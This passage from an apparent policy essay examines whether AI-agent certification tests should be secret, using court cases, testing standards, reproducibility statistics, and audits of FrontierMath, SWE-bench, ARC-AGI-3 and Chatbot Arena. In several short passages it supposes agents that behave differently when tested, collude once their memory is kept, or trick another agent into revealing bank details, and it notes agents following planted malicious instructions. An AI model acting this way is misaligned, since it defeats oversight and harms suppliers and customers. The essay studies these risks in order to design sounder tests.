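None of these four decisions depended on a demand to see test questions. The U.S. Supreme Court considered such a demand in *Detroit Edison Company v. National Labor Relations Board* (1979). Ten power plant employees had applied for six jobs maintaining the plant's instruments. All ten failed an aptitude test, and the company hired people from outside their bargaining unit. Their union challenged the test as unfair and asked to see it.

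According to the Supreme Court, the company gave the union the studies validating the test, an outside consultant's report on the testing programme, details of the scoring, sample questions and the raw scores without names. It withheld the live questions, the answer sheets and the scores of named employees. It later offered to show the questions and answer sheets to an industrial psychologist chosen by the union, but the union refused. The Sixth Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. the Detroit Edison Company* (1977) records that the union had argued it could police its contract only by examining the tests and papers itself.

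The labour board ordered the company to give everything directly to the union, on condition that the union kept the questions away from employees who might take the test. The Supreme Court rejected this part of the order by five votes to four. It called test secrecy "concededly critical" to the validity of such a programme. It doubted that the board's conditions would protect that secrecy, because a court might have had no power to punish the union for breaking them, and no penalty would have dealt with an accidental leak.

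*Detroit Edison* is weaker support for secret questions than a summary of the result suggests. The company had failed to argue before the board that the questions were irrelevant, so the justices considered only whether direct delivery to the union was a proper remedy. The Court was also interpreting a labour statute and did not address what due process requires. The union already knew the pass mark, the scoring method and the evidence for the test's validity, and it could have had an expert look at the questions. A certifier that published only the word "collusion" would give developers far less information, so it could hardly claim to be in the company's position.

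The cases are consistent with making the criterion public and keeping the questions secret, but none of the courts adopted that compromise as a general rule. The cases about liquor licences, housing applications and solvent disposal involved no questions to hide, so those judges never had to weigh secrecy against notice.

### When a private standard becomes part of the law

European law has recently gone further on access to the criterion. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. If a toy meets the relevant standard, the authorities presume it meets EU safety requirements. The standards bodies are private associations that sell copies of the standards and claim copyright in them.

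Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards on toy safety, and the Commission refused to protect the standards' copyright. In March 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the refusal. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public has an overriding interest in reading them. People need access to know their obligations and to check whether a product on sale meets the requirements.

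The ruling matters for AI because the EU's AI Act gives harmonised standards the same kind of legal effect for high-risk systems. It covers test design as well as the criterion, because one of the four standards sets out how a laboratory should simulate wear and corrosion before measuring how much nickel an object releases. Publishing such a method is fairly safe because a toy doesn't behave differently in a laboratory, but an AI agent can, as Volkswagen's cars did. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether the public interest would also extend to publishing the individual scenarios in a simulated market.

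### What exam candidates learn in advance

The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, most recently revised in 2014. The *Standards* asks testers to tell candidates beforehand as much about a test as is consistent with getting valid responses. This lets testers keep the questions secret, but gives them little room to withhold the test's purpose, the areas it covers or how they will score it. Where appropriate, candidates should also see sample questions and the criteria for scoring them.

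Applied to the purchasing agent, the advice might look like this.

| What candidates should learn | In the purchasing-agent test |
|---|---|
| Purpose and use of the result | A pass allows sale; who will see the score |
| Content areas | The kinds of purchase, rival buyer and supply shock |
| Format | A hundred simulated runs, with the messages the agent can send and any time limits |
| Scoring | What makes the software flag a run; at most two flags |
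| Sample items | A few retired runs, with the software's verdict and the reason for it |

The *Standards* also says that any information available to one candidate before a test should be available to all, free of charge. AI testers could easily break this rule by accident. A tester may well pilot its simulated market on the agents of one or two large developers, whose engineers will then know a lot about the rival buyers in it. To treat applicants equally, the tester would have to give all of them a similar account of those buyers.

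Another provision, much like *Debra P.*, is that if a test counts heavily towards graduation, there should be evidence that students had an opportunity to learn what it measures.

Truong and colleagues treat the SAT as a good example of open design partly because the College Board publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades in different demographic groups. A certifier of purchasing agents could similarly publish studies comparing agents' flagged runs with their later conduct in real markets.

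### How precise does the criterion have to be?

Publishing the standard "no collusion on prices; at most two flagged runs in a hundred" does not give developers fair notice, because it leaves out what makes the software flag a run. Suppose independent buyers would have paid 100 for a part. The software might flag any run in which the agent pays less than 95. It might instead flag any run in which the agent keeps its bids low as long as its rivals do the same, and punishes a rival that bids higher.

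Suppose one agent ignores its rivals, waits until suppliers are desperate to meet their quarterly targets, and pays 93. Another coordinates with its rivals in the way the conduct rule describes, but pays 97 because market conditions are against it. The price rule flags only the first agent, and the conduct rule flags only the second. A developer that has read only the words "no collusion" can't tell which agent it should build. It needs the scoring rule, and preferably a few worked examples of agents that pass and agents that fail.

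Publishing the price rule would encourage agents to collude down to 95.01. This does no harm if the certifier thinks a loss of almost 5% to suppliers is acceptable. More often the threshold will be a rough proxy for something else, and giving developers notice will then conflict with preventing gaming. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026), an opinion piece on an undisclosed government review process, discusses a similar problem with laws that cover AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers can know the threshold before they start training, but they can stay just below it or add capabilities afterwards with little extra computation. De Mooy would keep a public threshold as an initial screen and pair it with direct tests of what a model can do.

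De Mooy also cites a precedent for this kind of division from export controls, a field with strong reasons for secrecy. The American government has long published figures, such as the bit length of encryption keys, that companies can use to tell which products need review, while keeping its assessment methods classified. These figures determine whether a product faces review but not whether it passes, so the precedent covers only part of what a developer needs to know.

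A vague criterion causes more trouble than an imperfect number. If the certifier announces only that an agent must "behave safely in a market", one tester might write scenarios in which the agent can hoard medical parts during a shortage, and another might write scenarios about paying suppliers late. Both could defend their choice from the published words, but their tests would fail different agents. The scenarios would then determine what counts as safe, so keeping them secret would prevent developers from knowing the rule.

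To check whether its published documents tell developers enough, a certifier could give the documents to two separate teams, have each write its own scenario bank, and run the same agents through both. The psychologist Lee Cronbach proposed a similar experiment for educational tests in 1971. If most agents get the same result on both banks, the documents probably describe the criterion well enough for a developer to work from. If not, either the documents are too vague or the banks are too small to give consistent results, and the certifier would need larger banks to tell which.

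However, an agent might do something alarming that no published rule mentions, such as tricking a supplier's agent into revealing its bank details. It would be absurd to approve the agent just because its developer had no notice. The *General Electric* decision suggests a solution. The court let the agency's reading of the rule stand but refused to hold the company liable for breaking it, because the company had not had fair warning. A certifier could similarly refuse approval, add the new requirement to the published criterion, and let the developer fix the agent and reapply without a fee or a recorded failure. The developer would still bear the cost of the delay, and it would need to know why its agent had failed.

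### Public and private certifiers

The constitutional cases bind governments. When a federal court in Louisiana held a public landlord to elementary standards of fairness in *Ruffin v. Housing Authority of New Orleans* (1969), it quoted an earlier opinion that "the government as landlord is still the government" and so, unlike a private landlord, owes its tenants due process. By the same reasoning, a state agency that licensed purchasing agents would have to disclose its criteria, but a company that sold a voluntary safety label generally would not. Detroit Edison was a private employer, and its duty to give the union information came from a labour statute.

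Private certifiers face some legal limits. A developer can negotiate for notice in its contract, and some American courts expect private accreditation bodies to follow basic fair procedure even though the Constitution doesn't bind them. Certifiers also have a commercial reason to be open, because buyers have little reason to pay more for a labelled agent if they can't find out what the label requires.

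The hardest case is a private certificate that the law makes compulsory. American courts occasionally treat a private body as part of the government when it exercises public power, but a developer couldn't count on it. The European ruling was based on the legal effect of the standards, although private associations had written them. But the duty to release them fell on the Commission, which held copies, not on the associations. A legislature that gives private certificates legal force could avoid the uncertainty by requiring certifiers, in the same statute, to publish their criteria and scoring rules.

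## Can outsiders reproduce a result from a test they cannot see?

A developer can know all the criteria in advance and still be unable to tell whether the tester applied them correctly. Teachers in Houston were in this position in the early 2010s, when low scores from a private company's software became grounds for ending their contracts.

### The Houston teachers

The software, EVAAS, belonged to the company SAS and compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the statewide average. The result decided which of five ratings the teacher got. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its algorithms and code as trade secrets and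 wouldn't show them even to the district. The district didn't check the scores or pay anyone else to.

The district conceded that a teacher who tried to replicate her own score would fail. The teachers' expert saw far more of the underlying code than any teacher could, and he couldn't replicate the scores either. A typing mistake or a software bug could make a score wrong, but the district wouldn't promptly correct a known mistake. Correcting one teacher's score meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and the rerun might change every other teacher's score.

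The court relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them tested again. They had received a description of the laboratory's methods and had cross-examined its director, but the appeals court held that due process also required a chance to run their own tests. The Houston court applied the same reasoning to the teachers' scores. It added that the remedy was to overturn the district's policy while keeping the company's trade secrets protected.

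The court treated notice as a separate matter. It rejected the teachers' claim that the system was too vague, since they knew that they could lose their jobs over a low score and roughly how the scores worked. It also rejected the claim that the scores were irrational. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed there was good evidence of a correlation between the scores and a teacher's effect on test results. So even if a score is informative on average and everyone knows the rule for using it, the person who receives it can still have a good complaint that nobody can check it.

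The court only refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial; it didn't make a final ruling that the district had broken the law. The two sides settled that October (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to a union press release reposted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss any teacher who couldn't independently test or challenge them.

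The teachers were asking for something fairly simple, because the court defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly, by its own method and from the right data. A second calculation should therefore have given the same number. A purchasing agent, however, may behave differently each time it enters a simulated market, so two competent testers can get different results.

### Three ways to repeat a test

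| Check | What it can detect | What it is likely to miss | What the tester must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester repeats its own run | Chance variation, crashed runs, an unreliable connection to the agent | Any mistake the tester makes both times | Nothing |
| An independent party reruns the same content under confidentiality | Misreported results and faulty set-ups | Scenarios that happen to suit one agent, or that its developer has seen | Everything, to one trusted party |
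| An independent party builds a fresh test from the published design | Results that depend on particular scenarios, leaked content, a vague design | Individual mistakes in the original test | The design, to everybody |

A tester can repeat its own run without revealing the test. Outsiders still have to trust the result it reports, but repeating the run is worthwhile. Researchers at Princeton University, drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, urged NIST to evaluate an agent's reliability separately, because accuracy alone isn't enough.

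A confidential rerun resembles Detroit Edison's offer to let a psychologist of the union's choosing see its test. The reviewer can also read the scenarios and notice a faulty answer key. However, a reviewer who uses the tester's software will reproduce its bugs, and one who writes new software may get a different result just because the software differs. Each additional reader could also leak the test, though isolated hardware could reduce the number of people who need to see the content.

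Building a fresh test is the easiest of these checks for an outsider with no relationship to the tester, because it requires no access to the secret content. Zhang, Da and colleagues did roughly this when they wrote new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K. An outsider cannot build such a test if the tester also hides the design.

A fresh test may be harder or easier than the original. Opoku and Banahene cite Xiao and Cheng's (2026) reanalysis of HellaSwag, a public benchmark, in which models with no known exposure to the test scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals. Anyone who saw only that gap might have accused the developers of training on the test.

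Opoku and Banahene allow for this by subtracting the gap on their private control questions, which assumes that rewriting affects both sets similarly. They write the assumption as |*b*<sub>B</sub> − *b*<sub>C</sub>| ≤ ρ, where *b*<sub>B</sub> and *b*<sub>C</sub> are the gaps that rewriting alone would cause on the benchmark and on the controls, and they report how the conclusion changes as ρ grows. A tester of purchasing agents could more simply run a few reference agents through both markets, including one scripted to collude and one scripted not to. If the software flags the agent scripted not to collude more often in the new market, the new market is probably stricter.

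### How far apart two honest results can be

Suppose a tester puts an agent through 200 simulated runs and it passes 90% of them. If the runs are independent, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. A second tester who draws 200 fresh runs has the same standard error, so the difference between the two results has a standard error of √2 × 2.1, or 3.0 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% range: two honest testers can differ by about 5.9 points. If one reports 90% and the other 85%, neither has necessarily done anything wrong.

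Runs in a simulated market usually aren't independent, though. Suppose that the 200 runs take place in ten markets, with 20 runs in each, and that runs in the same market have a correlation of 0.2 because they share the same rivals. The variance then grows by a factor known as the design effect:

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8.

The standard error rises to 4.6 points, and two testers with fresh markets can differ by about 13 points. The 200 runs contain about as much information as 42 independent ones. Reducing the error substantially requires more markets, because even an unlimited number of runs in the same ten would leave a standard error of 4.2 points.

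A confidential rerun in the same ten markets would look much more reassuring. Both runs use the same draw of markets, so their results should usually fall within about 5.3 points of each other. But this close agreement is little evidence of how the agent would do in an eleventh market. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As the trade publication ExecutiveGov summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance across a wider population of similar ones. A certifier presumably cares about generalized accuracy, because no agent will ever trade in the tester's ten markets again.

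Near the cut-off, verdicts are even harder to reproduce than scores. If an agent can have at most two flagged runs in a hundred, one that colludes in 2% of runs has about a 68% chance of passing, so two independent testers will reach opposite verdicts about 44% of the time. For an agent that colludes in 10% of runs, they will disagree less than 1% of the time. The Houston scores had the same problem. The teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but the two scores received different ratings.

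A developer shouldn't treat a second tester's opposite verdict on a borderline agent as proof of a mistake. But a tester that uses only ten markets is also hard to refute, because a fresh test would have to fall to around 77% before anyone could confidently dispute its 90%. A certifier could address this by announcing beforehand how large a difference will count as a failure to reproduce, and requiring enough markets to make that difference small.

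### What a simulation report has to fix

Sampling error is only the part of the disagreement that statistics can predict. Two testers may also be running different tests without knowing it, unless the report of a simulation pins down at least the following:

- The random seeds, for the simulator and, where possible, for the agent. The same seed doesn't guarantee the same run, because an agent that words one offer differently may get a different reply, and the two markets then drift apart.
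- The background population. If the rival buyers are themselves AI models, the report needs their versions, instructions and settings. A tester that rents those models from a company may find that the company has withdrawn one of them by the following year.
- The harness, including the agent's memory, tools and computing budget, and what happens when a run crashes. Cruz and Aji suggest allowing one retry for a temporary infrastructure fault and fixing in advance how to score timeouts and combine repeated runs.
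- The exact version of the model under test. Model weights are a file that anyone holding them can keep, but a company can alter a model that it serves online without changing its name.

A tester could record all of this privately and show it only to an independent reviewer. Guidance on simulations of this kind is still thin. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, put evaluations of AI agents outside the scope of its best-practice document, on the ground that they raise further questions about reliability, the software around the model and the isolated environment it runs in. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft American guidance, described consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST.)

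### One model, two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on the foundation's semi-private games was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day.

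The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also carries the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's memory. The two harnesses' best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. When both used the "high" setting, the gap was wider, with the model scoring 54.8% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. With the setting at "none", the model still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter.

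OpenAI (2026) had explained most of this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. Its engineers were puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its own models, but other people can check the comparison because it used public games, and the engineers did not need to see any secret games to find the problem.

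ARC Prize says the harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. The foundation now reports scores from both, clearly labelled, but people sometimes quoted the scores without the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison.

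The 37-point difference is far larger than any of the sampling margins above. If two outside testers had got these results separately, without publishing their harnesses, each might have suspected the other of incompetence or dishonesty. Hiding the harness also does little to protect the scenarios.

In a safety test, a restrictive harness could be dangerous as well as unfair. A purchasing agent may be able to collude with its rivals only if it remembers how they behaved last week. If the tester's harness wipes the agent's memory after each purchase, the agent may pass and then start colluding once a customer runs it with its memory intact. The tester should use the memory settings that customers will use, either alone or in addition to the restrictive ones.

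### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek

CAISI has published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that use both public and secret benchmarks. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of which CAISI had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

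The response was mostly about politics. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said that "American AI dominates". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that the findings confirmed what people had long warned about Chinese models, and the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* highlighted the phrase "adversary AI". Outsiders have more reason to want to check a result when the tester's own department celebrates it, though none of this shows that the results were biased.

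Outsiders can check part of it. DeepSeek releases its model weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the same model on the public benchmarks. Results on private benchmarks are harder to check, as with CAISI's evaluation of a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, but by DeepSeek's own figures it matched models released about two months earlier. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were not public: the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier puzzle benchmark, and PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating software tools from one programming language to another.

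V4 scored above Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or within a point of it on all five science and mathematics benchmarks. It was well behind on the two non-public benchmarks, scoring 46% against 63% on ARC-AGI-2 and 44% against 60% on PortBench. One would expect this pattern if DeepSeek had trained on public questions, but also if V4 were worse at abstract puzzles and long programming tasks. V4 also trailed by 14 points on a set of hacking challenges that CAISI had taken from an existing university platform, so secrecy probably isn't the whole explanation.

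CAISI took some sensible precautions. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and published the computing budgets for the agent tasks. To rule out a faulty set-up, it also reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions. This is good evidence that the model was running properly, but weaker evidence that the PortBench set-up was sound, because there the model works through a separate agent harness. CAISI notes that its scores on another programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget.

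The eight-month figure depends on a further calculation. CAISI gives each model *i* an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and assumes that the probability of success is σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. It then fits these values to the results, weighting five subject areas equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning benchmark that CAISI listed for V4, so a result that most outsiders can't rerun may have strongly affected the total. A table of which model solved which task would let others see how much the figure changes without the secret benchmarks, and it wouldn't reveal any questions.

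CAISI described PortBench in one sentence and said it planned to publish an in-depth account later. Outsiders could use that sentence to build a test of the same general kind, but they could not tell whether a different result contradicted CAISI's. CAISI's reporting later became fuller. Its July 2026 assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, ran to 21 pages, with error bars and appendices on method.

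### Releasing every item, or only a sample

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes publishing such tables routinely, along with the questions, the test conditions and the models' responses. It argues that a total score can't distinguish a real improvement from contamination or from a test that has become too easy, whereas results on individual questions often can. To show that this is practical, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. The archive stores each original question separately from the version the model received, so that readers can see how the harness changed it.

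*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests how well models command 30 languages. Burkert and colleagues published their method and some illustrative sentences but kept the live questions private. An outsider could in principle hire linguists and build another M-GATE, but the results might not match, because the original test uses the sentences that were hardest for current models. A team that repeated the selection next year, with better models, would get a harder test. A published method of this kind needs to include the models used for the selection and their scores at the time.

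Cruz and Aji propose releasing every task after the event. This gives outsiders the most to check, but they have to wait until the event is over, and the organisers have to write a new test each time. By contrast, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that keeps test datasets from developers. Outside researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST uses common metrics to score models on them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

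For the purchasing agent, a certifier could publish one line for each run, giving an anonymous number for the market, whether the software flagged the run, and how the reference agents did in the same market. Developers would learn very little about the scenarios from this. Outsiders could calculate the correlation within markets instead of assuming 0.2, and check whether the verdict depended on one odd market. They still couldn't tell whether the software was right to flag a particular run, because that requires reading the log.

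## How do errors and bias survive in a secret test?

The developer of a failed agent has the strongest reason to look for mistakes in a secret test, but it can't see the questions. Developers whose agents pass have no reason to look. The tester can see everything, but it wrote the answers and presumably thinks they're correct.

### Ten wrong answers

Suppose a certifier also gives purchasing agents an exam of 200 questions, each of which lists several offers and asks which is cheapest. The tester forgot to include delivery charges in ten of them, so the answer key names the wrong offer. An agent that answers every question correctly scores

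190 / 200 = 95%,

and fails if the pass mark is 96%. Now suppose another developer's agent leaves out delivery charges in the same ten questions, because that developer's convention is to compare list prices. It agrees with all ten wrong answers, and can get eight of the other 190 questions wrong and still pass.

| Agent | Truly correct answers | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes delivery charges | 200 (100%) | 190 (95%) | Fail |
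| Leaves them out | 182 (91%) | 192 (96%) | Pass |

The first developer learns only that its agent scored 95%. It can't tell whether the ten mistakes were the tester's or the agent's, so it will probably train the agent further. The tester sees a good agent miss ten questions and may conclude that those questions are hard.

In the simulated market, a bad estimate of what independent buyers would have paid is the equivalent of a wrong answer. If the tester sets that price too high in three of the hundred runs, the software may flag an honest agent three times and fail it. If the tester sets it too low, an agent that colludes may pass. No developer will complain about that mistake, and the suppliers who lose money because of it won't know it happened.

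### The pyramid question

In October 1980, 830,000 American high-school students took the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT. One question asked how many faces would be exposed if a four-faced pyramid and a five-faced pyramid were joined at matching triangular faces. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, counted seven by subtracting the two joined faces from the total of nine. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old in Florida who could see his test, argued for five, because in two places a face from each pyramid lies in the same plane and the two form a single face. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reports that ETS accepted his answer and changed almost 250,000 scores, at a cost of $110,000.

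A Harvard graduate student then pointed out that placing one pyramid inside the other gives eight faces, which was also one of the choices. ETS agreed that this answer was correct but refused to give credit for it, saying the exam was not meant for mathematicians. Even a proven mistake may go uncorrected if the tester alone decides what to do about it.

According to Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, ETS had already used the pyramid question on an SAT in 1979, apparently without anyone challenging the answer. In the ETS research report *Pyramid Power*, Wainer (1981) examined the answers of almost 830,000 students and concluded that even detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue that ETS's answer was wrong.

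This is surprising, because testers have statistical methods for finding wrong answer keys. *Early Detection of Item Miskey on a CAT*, a simulation study of computerised exams, describes several. One estimates how often the best candidates give the keyed answer, which should be close to 100% for a sound question and much lower for a wrongly keyed one. But this works only if the best candidates disagree with the key. Most of the strong students probably made the same mistake as ETS, so the question looked normal.

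A certifier of AI agents might see a few dozen candidates, not 830,000, and many of them may be built on the same few models. If those models make the same mistake as the tester, the scores will look normal too.

Lowen's challenge came during a political fight over whether students should see their exams. In the late 1970s the consumer activist Ralph Nader and others said the tests were racially biased and demanded that ETS release more information about them. *Education Week* later credited their campaign with bringing about "truth-in-testing" laws in several states. New York's law, signed in 1979, required testing companies to let students see the questions and correct answers after an exam. In *Truth-in-Test Law Bodes and Ill Wind for SATs, ACTs*, Nader wrote that ETS had lobbied heavily against it.

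Lowen lived in Florida, so New York's law doesn't by itself explain his discovery. The law more likely explains what happened in 1982, when three New York students separately found a flawed question on the May SAT. The College Board, which sponsors the exam, rescored the mathematics section and told 3,000 colleges to expect new results. Education Week (1982) counted this as the fourth error found in the SAT in two years. It seems more likely that students were finding the kind of mistake that earlier students had no way to check than that the exam had become worse.

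### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. The research organisation Epoch AI developed it with more than 60 mathematicians and keeps all but twelve of the problems private. At its launch, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed each problem, and that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors in about 1 in 20.

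In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June, after a human review, and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, out of the original 350.

If the two figures are comparable, the second reviewers in 2024 caught only about one error in eight. The figures may not be quite comparable, because Epoch kept adding problems after the launch and the two reviews may have counted errors differently. The first estimate came from a random sample, which is normally a good precaution, but a random sample can't reveal errors that reviewers fail to notice.

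Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's posts, reports that the correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. The errors seem to have lowered most models' scores without favouring any one developer. That matters less on a leaderboard, where people mainly want to know which model is best, than in certification, where a fixed pass mark could have caused good systems to fail for nineteen months.

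### SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and automated tests hidden from the model check whether the change works. OpenAI made the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and discarding those with faults.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the audited tasks.

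OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a model had failed them, so flawed tasks are probably more common among them than among the other 362. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, since the audit didn't cover those 362.

The most common flaw was that tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution with a differently named function fails. A model that has memorized the original programmer's solution will use the right name. OpenAI found that every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original solution, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some tasks.

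These tests are a real example of the problem with the answer key that left out delivery charges. They reject some correct work and reward models that share an arbitrary convention, in this case because the models have seen the answers. Flawed questions can therefore increase the advantage a model gets from contamination, since it can't deduce a name it was never given.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate is OpenAI's own and doesn't directly measure the benchmark's non-public tasks.

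Some of the SWE-bench Pro tests were too lenient and passed incomplete work. The best models had passed 80.3% of the public tasks, a larger share than OpenAI considered sound, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail, though other people can check its claims about public tasks. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified started from the tasks that o3 failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but was unlikely to find tests that were too easy. If a certifier relied on developers to report errors, it would probably correct the errors that hurt developers and leave the rest, making the test slightly easier with every correction. In the purchasing-agent test, the suppliers have the opposite interest, so the certifier could let an expert they choose look for agents that passed when they shouldn't have.

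### When one developer has special access

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch AI did not acknowledge OpenAI's support for the benchmark until then. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold, and Epoch was still finalising that set. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement.

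Epoch replied that its contract had barred it from disclosing the relationship without OpenAI's permission. It admitted that it should have been more open with contributors and promised to announce sponsorship and access from the start in future. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that OpenAI had not yet answered when asked whether it had used its access in training o3.

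None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a promise not to train on a test doesn't rule out other uses, such as trying several versions of a model on it and releasing the one that scores best. OpenAI's ownership also limited who could look for errors. Epoch could test any company's model on the commissioned problems, but it couldn't show them to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. A rival that suspected a wrong answer would have needed OpenAI's consent before an independent expert could check it.

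A dispute over the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was about private attempts, not private questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test several variants of a model before release and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google had received 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4% of all the Arena's data, and that even limited extra data could improve a model's performance on similar prompts by up to 112% relative to its starting level.

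Testing many variants can raise a score by luck alone. Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and users' votes measure each one's rating with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average.

LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, disputed several of the paper's claims. It told The Decoder that it ranks only the model a company finally releases and tries to satisfy every request for testing. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. It also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants.

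LMArena is right that the effect of luck fades as fresh votes come in. If a rating combines 2,000 early votes with 18,000 fresh ones, only about a tenth of those 20 points will remain. But some variants may also suit the Arena's voters better than others, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage. The programmer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first reply ignored this kind of selection, which encourages companies to game the leaderboard and hides the scores of the variants they discard.

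Repeated attempts would be a bigger problem in certification. Suppose an agent colludes in 5% of runs. Its chance of passing rises from about 12% to about 72% if its developer can try ten times, with fresh runs each time, and report only the best result. Somebody who read every scenario would find nothing wrong. A certifier could address this by publishing the number of attempts each developer made, which would reveal nothing about the scenarios.

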